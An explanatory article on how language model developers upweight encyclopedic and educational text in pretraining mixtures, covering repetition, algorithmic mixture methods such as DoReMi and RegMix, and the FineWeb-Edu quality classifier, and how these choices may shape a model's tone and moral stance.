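# Upweighting encyclopedic and educational text in language model pretraining

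## How a training mixture is built and why its weights can change a model's tone

A large language model produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time, and it learns to do this from an enormous body of existing writing. Most of that writing comes from web pages, and much of the rest comes from books, Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. Developers decide how much of each source to use in training. For years they have given encyclopedic and educational writing a larger share of the training text than it has in the text they collect, mainly because the resulting models score better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. This is called upweighting. The usual baseline for comparison is the raw web, meaning text extracted from web crawls with only light cleaning.

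Upweighting may also change a model's tone and how it handles moral questions. A model trained on a lot of encyclopedia prose might write that way even when nobody has asked it to, and might then report moral views without endorsing any of them. Researchers have seldom tested this directly. Most of the evidence is about the training data alone, a model not yet trained as an assistant, or a finished assistant that later training has changed in other ways too. A result at one of these stages may not hold at the next.

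### From raw text to an assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. During training, the model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.11. The procedure makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

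This penalty doesn't distinguish what a text says from how its author says it. A model lowers it by learning that Paris is the capital of France, and also by learning that people on forums write "tbh" and that encyclopedia entries open with a definition. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) point out in *The FineWeb Datasets* that almost any task can be written as a prefix, such as an English sentence followed by "translated to French is", whose natural continuation is the answer. The same applies to tone, so the most likely continuation of a prefix in textbook style is more textbook prose.

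Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining. Many also run a mid-training stage, a late part of pretraining (often about the last tenth) that uses a richer mix of selected data. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions because the text looks like an exam paper. Post-training, later training on example conversations, preferences or rewards, turns the base model into an assistant.

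These stages overlap more than their names suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models built by a team led by the Allen Institute for AI, which released all of the training data. The first stage uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and mid-training adds only 100 billion. The team included example instructions and written-out reasoning in mid-training to prepare the model for later training. A "base" model can therefore have already been trained on a fair amount of assistant-style text, so its tone does not come only from web pages and books.

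### Weights, epochs and ways to raise a share

Ettinger and colleagues distinguish the data pool, which is everything the developers have collected and cleaned, from the data mix, which is what the model actually reads. The mix may contain some of the pool several times over and leave out much of the rest. A source's mixture weight is its share of the tokens in the mix. One full pass through a source is an epoch, and the two quantities are linked:

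epochs = weight × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

One pass through a hypothetical encyclopedia of 5 billion tokens would fill 0.5% of a training run of 1 trillion tokens. If the developers give the encyclopedia a weight of 2%, the model trains on 20 billion tokens from it, which is four passes, or epochs. A web crawl of 5 trillion tokens with a weight of 80% in the same run gets only 0.16 epochs, so the model never trains on most of it.

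According to *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), a few epochs can work about as well as fresh data, while heavier reuse brings diminishing returns. Olmo 3's developers avoided repeating any domain more than roughly four to seven times. Such limits matter a lot for small sources in long runs. At seven epochs, the invented encyclopedia could fill 3.5% of a 1-trillion-token run but only 0.35% of a 10-trillion-token run, so repeating it would not be enough to make 40% of a modern mixture sound like an encyclopedia.

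Developers therefore also use two other methods. The first is to filter the web with a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents. Developers then keep only the high-scoring documents, or include the best ones several times. Penedo and colleagues used this method to reduce a web collection of 15 trillion tokens to an educational subset of 1.3 trillion. Filtering raises the share of explanatory text by removing other text. For example, if explanatory pages are 10% of a crawl, and a filter keeps all of them but only one in six of the other pages, they become 40% of what remains, and no page is repeated. The second method is to have a language model write or rewrite text in the wanted style, usually that of a textbook. The supply of this synthetic data has no obvious limit.

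Repetition, filtering and synthetic text all raise the weight of explanatory writing, but they are likely to affect tone differently. Repetition exposes the model to the same sentences again. Filtering removes other kinds of writing wholesale, along with whatever moral attitudes were common in them. Synthetic text carries over the style of the model that generated it, which may be an assistant trained to be polite and to avoid certain content.

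### One moral question in three registers

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as an encyclopedia entry, a textbook, a forum discussion or an opinion piece. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) applies this concept from corpus linguistics to training data. The English web corpus it draws on has about 695 billion tokens automatically labeled as informational description (wikis and information sites), 416 billion as opinion, 314 billion as forum discussion and 100 billion as instructions such as recipes. These counts overlap because a page can carry more than one label.

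A model's default tone is the style it uses when the prompt, the text it receives to continue or answer, does not call for a particular style. Its moral stance is what its text endorses, condemns, reports neutrally or avoids on moral questions. Tone and stance often change together, but one can change without the other, as different answers to the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?" can show.

Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires editors to attribute opinions to the people who hold them and not to take sides in the article's own voice. Editors may report that a named writer called genocide the epitome of evil, but they may not call genocide evil in the article's own voice. An entry on meat would therefore read something like *"Some philosophers argue that killing animals for food is unjustifiable where alternatives exist; others hold that humane farming is permissible."* Editors also give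 each view space in proportion to its prominence in sources they consider reliable, so a neutrally worded article can still convey a good deal about which moral views are respectable.

Textbooks are written to teach. Under Wikipedia's "What Wikipedia is not" policy, an encyclopedia article should instead summarise accepted knowledge and leave leading questions and worked problems to textbooks. Editors must also turn commands into reports, for example by changing "Do not give aspirin" into a statement that the World Health Organization advises against aspirin. On the question of eating meat, a university ethics textbook might include the exercise *"Consider the argument from suffering. Which premise would a defender of meat-eating reject?"*, which instructs students without giving a verdict. A reading book for eight-year-olds might just print *"We must be kind to animals."* This gives a verdict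 in an impersonal and patient tone, with no sign that anyone disagrees.

A forum poster states a moral judgment in the first person: *"I gave up meat six years ago and honestly I can't respect people who know how farms work and carry on."* Another poster replies with the opposite judgment and a joke about bacon. The Wikipedia policy suggests that contributors who want to persuade people of their opinions use a blog or forum.

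Adding more educational text can change a model's moral tone in different ways, depending on the kind of text. Replacing forum threads with encyclopedia entries should lead the model to give fewer moral verdicts and more attributed positions. If children's textbooks replace the threads instead, the model could give just as many verdicts as before, but without the first person or visible disagreement.

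### How the weights could reach the tone

In the standard idealised account, a change in shares can alter the style of a particular reply because a model trained on a mixture has to infer from the text so far which part of the mixture it is in. The text "ok so unpopular opinion but" most likely comes from a forum post, and "In applied ethics," from something more formal. Predicting the next token well requires this inference, so training rewards it.

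Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They were after something else, namely why a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In their setting every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its words follow one another. Short biographies in a wiki, for instance, tend to move from name to nationality to occupation. A model that fits the training distribution exactly then predicts as follows:

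P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The model averages the predictions of all possible concepts, weighting each by how well it explains the prompt. The original uses an integral because concepts may vary continuously. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) uses the same result for models trained only on samples from invented languages. This weighted average is the predictor with the lowest possible loss, and as the text gets longer, the weight concentrates on the language that generated it.

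Put "register" in place of "concept", and Bayes' rule gives the weighting:

P(register | prompt) ∝ mixture weight × P(prompt | register)

The mixture weight acts as the prior, which is the probability the model assigns to a register before processing any text. Multiplying it by the probability of the prompt, given that the document belongs to that register, gives a score for each register. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns them into probabilities.

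Suppose the mixture holds only explanatory text and forum text, and the developers raise the explanatory share from 10% to 40%. A neutral prompt, one equally likely in either register, gives no evidence about which register it belongs to, so the probability of each style equals its share of the mixture. The model therefore continues a neutral prompt in explanatory style 10% of the time before the change and 40% after.

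Next take a prompt that is 20 times likelier in forum text. Before the change, the explanatory product is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the forum product is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the explanatory probability is 0.1 ÷ 18.1, or about 0.6%. After it, the products are 0.4 and 12, and the probability is 0.4 ÷ 12.4, or about 3%. The same sum for other prompts gives this:

| Prompt | Explanatory continuations at 10% weight | At 40% weight | Change in percentage points |
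|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times likelier in forum text | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7 |
| 5 times likelier in forum text | 2.2% | 11.8% | 9.6 |
| Neutral | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| 5 times likelier in explanatory text | 35.7% | 76.9% | 41.2 |
| 20 times likelier in explanatory text | 69.0% | 93.0% | 24.0 |
| 200 times likelier in explanatory text | 95.7% | 99.3% | 3.6 |

The change in weights raises the odds of explanatory against forum text from 1:9 to 2:3, and it multiplies the odds by six for every prompt. The effect is large when the odds are near even, but barely noticeable when the prompt already strongly favors one kind of text.

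Under this model, therefore, upweighting educational text changes default behaviour much more than strongly cued behaviour. A prompt that opens with an angry forum rant still produces forum text about 97% of the time, even with the educational mixture. The shift is largest for prompts that lean slightly towards explanation. A plain question such as "Is it wrong to eat meat?" could be one of these prompts, since it might head an encyclopedia-style explainer, an exam paper or a forum thread, but this would need to be measured.

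### How closely trained models follow the arithmetic

The figures above are an illustration with two invented registers and round numbers. Parts of the mechanism, however, have experimental support.

The cleanest support for the Bayesian account comes from artificial languages, where the experimenter knows the hidden source of each text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from grammars with five two-way choices, 32 combinations in all, and trained a small model on them. They then tried to identify the hidden choices from the model's internal activity using simple classifiers, which worked better as the prompt grew longer, as the account predicts. They also trained comparison models on texts that often began with labels stating the choices. When tested without labels, models that had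 been shown three or five of the choices did no better than chance on five-token prompts, but they largely caught up by 50 or 100 tokens. A model's sensitivity to a faint cue thus depends on how its training data was formatted, which the formula does not account for.

For base models trained on real text, a close counterpart to the neutral prompt is a prompt with almost no content. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports such a test on models trained on known mixtures of web text, books, code and Wikipedia. Each model generated 2,048 texts, each starting from a single random token. A classifier trained on the original sources then sorted the outputs by source, and for most sources the proportions were close to the true mixture weights.

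*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar exercise across many models, with 5,000 to 10,000 samples from each. The share of web-like text in a model's free output correlated at 0.916 with the share of web text in its training data. Lower-level features of style correlated more weakly, so a model can reproduce the proportions of its sources more closely than their style. This complicates any claim about tone, which depends largely on those lower-level features.

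*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) also provides direct evidence that a cue about the source shifts tone. Gao, Wettig and colleagues sampled 4,096 short texts from a base model prompted with only a start marker, and another 4,096 with the address en.wikipedia.org in front. The address lowered the average toxicity score from an automatic classifier, even in a model pretrained in the ordinary way, without address labels on its documents. The score with the address was lower still in a model trained with such labels. On benchmark questions, however, suitable web addresses made almost no difference to the ordinary model (an average of 55.8 against 55.7). Because the experiment changes the prompt and not the weights, it supports the part of the formula that concerns evidence but does not test the part that concerns the prior.

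### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that registers don't affect each other, so changing the weights changes how often the model writes like a forum poster but not what it writes when it does. Real models use the same parameters for every register, so an argument learned from an ethics textbook can appear in a forum-style reply, and a calm manner might spread the same way. *LLMSurgeon* (2026), which presents a method for estimating a model's training mixture from its output, makes a similar simplifying assumption. It allows the mix of domains to shift slightly between training and generation, for example through underfitting or sampling settings, but assumes that the character of each domain stays the same. If registers do affect each other, upweighting could have more effect on strongly cued behaviour than the table indicates.

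A smaller difficulty is that the weights are measured in tokens, while the prior for the start of a document depends on the number of documents. One book of 100,000 tokens has the same weight as a hundred forum threads of 1,000 tokens each, but it has only one opening instead of a hundred. Upweighting books may therefore affect the first lines of a reply less than giving the same weight to encyclopedia entries, most of which are short.

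Post-training is by far the largest omission from this account, and for finished assistants it may matter more than everything above. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 openly available models from four families brief openings with no topic, such as "Actually,", and collected 256,000 continuations. They left out the chat template, the fixed markers that normally surround a user's words. The families had marked preferences. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while Meta's Llama models favoured literature, at 9.1%. These preferences could come from the training mixture or from post-training, because all the models had been through post-training and the study has no matched base models. When the experimenters put the template back, the models' output was often only a question about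 what the user wanted to discuss.

The template is a very strong cue, and a model learns what follows it mostly in post-training. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), base and post-trained models continued eight vague prompts 50 times each, and the post-trained model covered a much narrower range of topics in every domain tested. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that base models are generally better than instruction-tuned ones at continuing a text in the style of its genre. Post-training seems to set its own default and weaken the model's response to register cues, the two things the formula describes. A reader therefore cannot tell from an assistant's even-handed answer about eating meat whether the tone comes from encyclopedias in its pretraining data or from a few thousand example conversations written later.

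## Repeating Wikipedia and books, from GPT-3 to Olmo 3

OpenAI chose the training mixture for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, largely by judgement. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain that they sampled the sources they considered better more often than the rest, accepting a little overfitting in exchange. A model overfits when it learns the exact wording of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The tokens, weights and epochs below come from the paper, and the other two columns are calculated from them by division.

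| Source | Tokens collected | Share of collected tokens | Weight in training | Weight ÷ share | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered by similarity to reference texts | 410 billion | 82.2% | 60% | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11.0% | 8% | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 5.0 | 3.4 |

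Wikipedia's weight in GPT-3's training mix is five times its share of the collected text. The real multiple may be closer to six, because the published weights are whole percentages and 3.4 passes over 3 billion tokens make 10.2 billion, or 3.4% of the 300-billion-token run. The WebText2 figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its 22% weight would require 3.5 passes over 19 billion tokens, but the published figure is 2.9. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts WebText2 at 22.9 billion tokens, which does give 2.9 passes and lowers WebText2's multiple to about 4.8.

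GPT-3's developers repeated Wikipedia and the smaller of their two book sets, Books1. Books1's share of the training mix was more than triple its share of the collected tokens. Books2, the larger set, made up less of the mix than of the collected tokens, and the developers trained the model on at most half of it. Together, Wikipedia and the two book sets went from 14% of the collected tokens to 19% of the mix. WebText2 gained far more, about 18 percentage points. It consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, so the developers upweighted pages shared on Reddit more than reference works.

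In the idealised account above, a neutral prompt would draw Wikipedia-style text 0.6% of the time at proportional weights and 3% of the time at OpenAI's weights, which is still too rare to have much effect on default tone. The style of the books is harder to determine because Brown and colleagues call them only "internet-based books corpora", which could mean novels as easily as textbooks. The paper also describes only one mixture, so its results include no comparison that could isolate the weights' effect on the model's style.

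Other developers of the period made similar choices with different numbers. For its 2021 model Gopher, DeepMind set Wikipedia at 2% of the training data, so that the model would read all of it once, and computer code at 3%. It then tried seven ways of dividing the rest and chose one based on how well models predicted several sets of test text. The chosen division gave books 30% of the remainder, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021).

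Published figures for Wikipedia's share of the Pile, a public dataset from 2020 with 22 sources, differ by a factor of six. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) puts Wikipedia at 9.2% of the default mix and the three book collections at another 9.2%. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists the size of each source after repeats, with Wikipedia at 19 of about 1,254 gibibytes, or 1.5%. The gap is most likely due to different units. Xie and colleagues cut documents into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens and counted the chunks, which would favour sources with many short documents. Percentages reported for other datasets may also depend heavily on what was counted.

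### What repetition costs

OpenAI had no good measure of what it was giving up by repeating text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) provided one in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on subsets of C4, a cleaned web crawl. In one set of runs, they fixed the amount of computation and varied the amount of distinct text, so models with less text trained on it more times. Each smaller subset was contained in the larger ones, which kept differences in content from distorting the comparison. They then measured loss, the average prediction penalty, on C4 text held out from training.

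Training for a few passes over the same data was almost as good as training on new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. Additional passes helped less and less until they stopped helping, and some models trained for very many passes got worse midway through training.

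To describe the decline, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of tokens a model reads with a smaller number of effective tokens, meaning the amount of fresh text that would have done the same good. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, their formula is:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

They fitted the constant R* to their runs and got about 15. When R is small, the formula gives nearly U × (1 + R), so a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one. When R is very large, the exponential disappears and the total levels off at 16U. No number of passes over a billion tokens will be worth more than 16 billion fresh ones. Putting some values into the formula gives:

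| Epochs | Worth this many epochs of fresh text | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 7 | 5.9 | 69% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |

By this measure, GPT-3's 3.4 passes over Wikipedia were worth about 3.2 passes' worth of fresh text, so OpenAI lost very little by repeating it. This estimate stretches the result, because Muennighoff and colleagues always repeated the whole training set, whereas OpenAI repeated a few small sources inside a large body of text that the model mostly saw once or not at all. The formula also leaves out the damage that extreme repetition can do, so it underestimates the loss of the models this harmed, including one trained for 44 epochs.

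Loss on held-out web text doesn't directly measure tone, and repetition may affect the two differently. A repeated token becomes less valuable because the model has already learned most of what the passage can teach. But in the Bayesian account, a source's influence on the default style depends on its mixture weight, which counts the tenth reading of an encyclopedia entry as much as the first. If real models behave this way, repetition could keep shifting a model's default register after the model has largely stopped learning from the text. This is a conjecture, and the runs in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* can't test it because they used text from a single crawl.

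### Repeating the best of the web

Later developers have applied repetition more to filtered web pages than to Wikipedia. The supply of web pages is much larger, and the question becomes whether a developer with limited text should discard most of it, rather than how often to reuse one small source.

Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, compared repeating high-quality text with training on new text in German, which has a lot of web text but far less than English. They scored 496 million web documents for coherence, information value and educational quality, and kept the 5% that passed all three filters, about 28 billion tokens. They trained one model with 350 million parameters on 3.6 passes through this filtered text, a total of 100 billion tokens, and a second on one pass through 100 billion tokens of randomly chosen pages. Averaged over six benchmarks, the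 first scored 39.2 and the second 34.4. With 1 billion parameters, the gap was slightly wider, at 5.1 points. When they doubled the training of the smaller models, the one trained on the filtered text, by then repeated about seven times, still beat the one trained on new pages.

Repetition alone doesn't explain the result, so the core's content clearly mattered. When the model read another team's filtered German dataset 4.8 times, it averaged 33.1, slightly worse than with random pages. The core added 9.5 points on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, but under 2 points on a broad knowledge test. A filter that selects for textbook-like clarity would be expected to help most on school science questions.

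The German team then trained the models further on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, making this one of the few repetition studies to test something close to a finished assistant. Three language models judged the answers. For the 1-billion-parameter models, they marked 24.0% of answers correct after training on the core and 18.0% after training on random pages, so the advantage persisted through a short round of post-training. The judges rated quality and correctness, and the study did not measure tone. Aynetdinov and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they did not test for toxicity, demographic bias or harmful stereotypes, and they warn that educational text can carry social biases which repeated exposure might amplify.

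Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the approach to a much larger scale in *Loop the Loopies!*. They trained Loopie, a model with 20 billion parameters, for four epochs on about 570 billion tokens of filtered web text, or 2.28 trillion tokens in all. They repeated the text because, in their earlier work, repeating good text had beaten a single pass through a larger and worse collection. The paper is mainly about the model's architecture. It evaluates the pretrained model on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning but doesn't compare four epochs with one. It is evidence that developers now trust repetition at this scale, but it adds little about the effects of repetition.

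### When an algorithm sets the weights

The human preference for Wikipedia looks less justified when an algorithm chooses the weights. DoReMi, a method from Xie and colleagues, sets the weights for a large model by training two small ones. The first, the reference model, trains on the default mix and shows how well a model of that size can learn each source. The second, the proxy model, trains while the algorithm adjusts the weights. At every step, the algorithm calculates each source's excess loss, meaning how much worse the proxy predicts it than the reference does. It multiplies the source's weight by e raised to that excess, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. This shifts weight toward sources that the proxy can still learn to predict better, and away from those that are very easy or too unpredictable to learn, since both models do equally well on them. The large model then trains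 on the average weights over the run.

Xie and colleagues ran this on The Pile with small models of two sizes:

| Source | Default weight | DoReMi, 280-million-parameter proxy | DoReMi, 1-billion-parameter proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (broad web crawl) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (another web collection) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Three book collections together | 9.2% | 3.6% | 10.2% |
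| PhilPapers (philosophy papers) | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.6% |

Both proxies gave web text much more weight, but they differed on Wikipedia and books. The smaller proxy cut Wikipedia by a quarter and books by more than half, and put most of the weight on the general crawl. The larger proxy shifted weight to a different web collection and left Wikipedia and books slightly above where they started. On a second dataset, which Google had built for an earlier model, DoReMi assigned 5% to Wikipedia, 17% to books and only 4% to forums, close to the weights Google had tuned by testing models on benchmarks.

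An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the smaller proxy's weights averaged 26.6% on five question-answering and word-prediction tests, compared with 20.0% with the default weights. It scored 10 points higher on TriviaQA, which draws on Wikipedia, even though its training mix contained less Wikipedia text. It also predicted held-out text from all 22 sources, including Wikipedia, better than the default model did.

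A model can get better at writing in an encyclopedic register even when its training data contains less encyclopedic text, presumably because the rest of the mix teaches it grammar, facts and formal prose. So developers may not need to repeat Wikipedia for a model to be able to write like it. By the Bayesian account, repetition would mainly affect how often the model writes that way unasked. Xie and colleagues measured perplexity and test accuracy, and did not check this.

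Their results may also depend on details of the setup. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) reports that DoReMi's weights "do not perform as published" when used to train 1-billion-parameter models. Those models used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while Xie and colleagues used 256,000, and nobody seems to know why that should change the best mixture.

In RegMix, Liu and colleagues trained 512 models, with 1 million parameters each, on random mixtures of 17 sources from The Pile. They fitted a regression to predict a model's loss from its mixture, used it to score a large number of mixtures they hadn't trained on, and averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. The regression's ranking of mixtures had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking for models a thousand times larger.

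In 64 models with 1 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that loss on Pile-CC tracked benchmark scores better than loss on Wikipedia did. They had expected Wikipedia loss to track the scores most closely, since many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia text. They therefore looked for the mixture with the lowest predicted Pile-CC loss, which was 87% Pile-CC and 1.6% Wikipedia. Choosing web text as the target largely explains why the mixture contains so much of it.

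In a simpler comparison from the same paper, which is harder to dismiss, a model trained only on Pile-CC averaged 46.8 on 14 benchmarks. That equals the score with DoReMi's weights and beats the 45.1 with The Pile's hand-set weights, while RegMix's own mixture scored 47.3. RegMix's largest gain over the hand-set weights was on HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending to a story or a set of instructions. The other benchmarks lean towards common sense, reading and school science. Benchmarks that tested more obscure facts might have favored Wikipedia more.

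DoReMi's smaller proxy model raised the weight of philosophy papers tenfold, and in RegMix's simpler regression, a larger share of them lowered the loss on every other source. These papers come from PhilPapers, which probably has the highest concentration of explicit moral argument in The Pile. Neither team tested models on moral questions, so it is unknown whether the extra philosophy affected how models answer them.

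Most of the apparent conflict between these methods and the German result comes from how each team divides its data. The methods favour broad web text, while the German result favours discarding 95% of it. DoReMi and RegMix mainly treat a web crawl as one source with one weight, so neither can give a clear explanation of photosynthesis more weight than a page of hotel listings from the same crawl. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that defining sources by where the text came from allows only coarse control. Their results are evidence against giving Wikipedia a large weight just because it is Wikipedia, but they don't show whether encyclopedia-like pages within the crawl deserve more.

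### Deciding document by document

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues collected 9 trillion cleaned tokens, about 50% more than the first training stage needed. They still repeated some of the text, using a method they call quality-aware upsampling, in which better documents appear more often than worse ones. A companion method, token-constrained mixing, sets each source's share of the training data, taking into account how much text that source has.

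A hypothetical example shows why developers might prefer graded repetition to a simple cut-off. Suppose the pool and the training budget are both 100 billion tokens. With a cut-off, the model could train on the best quarter of the pool four times and ignore the rest. With grading, it could train on the best quarter 2.5 times, the second quarter once and half of the third quarter once, and skip the last quarter. Both plans use the whole budget. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the fourth pass over the best quarter is worth about 85% of a first pass over equally good text. Developers gain by replacing some of that repetition with a first pass over the second quarter, provided its pages are at least 85% as useful as those in the best quarter.

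The two plans would also affect tone differently. If the quality score favours explanatory prose, the cut-off removes other registers wholesale. Grading shifts the balance towards explanation but keeps more of those registers and the political and moral attitudes that come with them. Under both plans, the model trains most on text that meets the chosen definition of quality. Ettinger and colleagues tuned their choices on small models using a suite of capability benchmarks, and the headline results for their main assistant cover mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat.

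The developers of K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, removed duplicates across 99 web snapshots so that any repetition in training would be deliberate (*K2-V2*, 2025). They then repeated documents according to quality signals. The one they recommend in particular is the number of years a document persists on the web, which has nothing to do with style. Reference pages and well-known essays probably last, but so do legal notices and scripture. A mixture built this way could favour settled, widely copied text of many kinds, including text with firm moral verdicts.

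K2-V2's pretraining data also includes roughly 950 billion words of questions and answers that an instruction-tuned model wrote from web documents, alongside about 3.5 trillion words of English web text. That much assistant-style prose might well affect the base model's default tone more than the choice of which web pages to repeat. K2-V2's developers ran a safety evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, but they would have needed a second model trained without the repetition to learn how it affected the results.

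### Saving the best text for last

Developers also upweight selected text near the end of pretraining, either in mid-training or in a final cool-down, when updates to the model shrink towards zero. Small sources can make up a much larger share of the text in these stages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes the training of Comma, a model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Its cool-down of 37.7 billion tokens used a collection of open-access books twice, along with textbooks from two free libraries, LibreTexts and PressBooks. These three sources supplied about 8.1 billion tokens, or 21% of the cool-down. Web pages from Common Crawl supplied 12%, although the developers had collected more than three times as much text from Common Crawl as from the three book sources.

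Over a run of a trillion tokens, 8.1 billion is less than 1%. Whether it matters for tone depends on the order of the training data, which the Bayesian account leaves out. This cool-down should barely change the model's default style if that style reflects the average of all the training data, but books and textbooks could have an influence closer to 21% if it reflects the most recent data. Sampling unprompted text from the model before and after the cool-down would test this with little compute.

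The German experiments suggest that late exposure to the filtered core gives much, but not all, of the benefit on benchmarks. A model trained only on random pages averaged 34.4, and one trained only on the core averaged 39.2. A model trained on random pages for the first half and the core for the second averaged 37.6, about two-thirds of the way from the lower score to the higher.

*Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, credits late upsampling of selected domains to Blakeney and colleagues (2024) and reports a test of it. The Jais team changed the mixture for the last 10% of training in a model with 2.7 billion parameters and compared four alternatives with continuing the original mix. The one they chose doubled the share of mathematics to 40%, and cut general web text from 40% to 24% and Arabic from 28% to 20%. Average scores rose from 42.5 to 42.7 in Arabic and from 47.5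 to 47.7 in English, while the mathematics score fell from 3.4 to 2.4. The team describes consistent improvements and gains of 5–9%, but the gains in these scores are much smaller, and the mathematics score got worse. Developers now use the end of training to give extra weight to mathematics and code, and encyclopedic text has become a minor ingredient.

The Jais team collected 26 billion tokens of text relevant to moral tone, including Arabic literature and poetry, scientific textbooks, and religious texts with commentary that experts reviewed entry by entry. The English benchmarks in the comparison included CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence about a different group. But the published result is an average over 11 benchmarks, so a better reading comprehension score could have hidden any increase in stereotyping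 caused by late upsampling.

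## FineWeb-Edu and filtering the web for educational value

A quality classifier scores every page, so it can separate useful pages from useless ones within a crawl, which DoReMi and RegMix couldn't do. The best-documented one produced FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token educational subset of FineWeb that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024. FineWeb contains cleaned English text from 96 snapshots of the Common Crawl web archive. Hugging Face also released the prompt, the classifier and the models it compared, so outsiders can check what the filter selects.

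Developers still use FineWeb-Edu and its scoring prompt. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on the dataset, and *TBDFiltering* (2026) presents a filtering method that reuses the prompt. The prompt's criteria for a good page have therefore influenced the training text of models developed outside Hugging Face.

### How the filter scores a page

Penedo and colleagues had a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate how useful 460,000 random pages from one FineWeb snapshot would be for teaching. Each page starts at zero and can earn up to five points. The team focused the prompt on grade-school teaching to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the team's longer web report, they also tried two other models and a panel of all three, and found Llama alone the most reliable.

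Suppose an animal charity has a web page for schools called "Where does our meat come from?" The page defines intensive and free-range farming, describes a hen's life under each, gives two arguments for eating meat and two against, and ends by asking for donations. A plausible scoring would be:

| Point | What earns it | The charity's page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even alongside advertising | Earned, since it explains how farms work |
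| 2 | Material "pertinent to education", even if superficial or disorganised | Earned |
| 3 | Coherent text that "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula" | Earned, since it defines its terms and explains them in order |
| 4 | Text like a textbook chapter, clear and consistent, with little irrelevant material | Not earned, because it has no exercises and asks for money |
| 5 | Outstanding teaching text, "devoid of any non-educational or complex content" | Not earned |

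The page scores 3, just enough to stay in the dataset. It would probably score 3 even if the charity deleted both arguments for eating meat, because no criterion mentions balance, attribution or neutrality. A forum thread on the same question would probably score 0 or 1, however thoughtful the posters were. The prompt therefore favours text that reads like a textbook over text that reads like an encyclopedia. The team did not count pages of simple moral instruction, such as "We must be kind to animals", but by aiming at young pupils it may have raised their share along with that of simple science.

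To score the rest of FineWeb, the team trained a much smaller classifier to imitate Llama's ratings. An existing embedding model, which the team left unchanged, turns each page into a list of numbers that represent its content. A linear regression then predicts the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The team fitted the weights on 410,000 of the rated pages and held back 50,000 for testing. It rounded the predictions to whole numbers and kept every page with a 3 or higher, so a raw prediction of about 2.5 was enough. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours.

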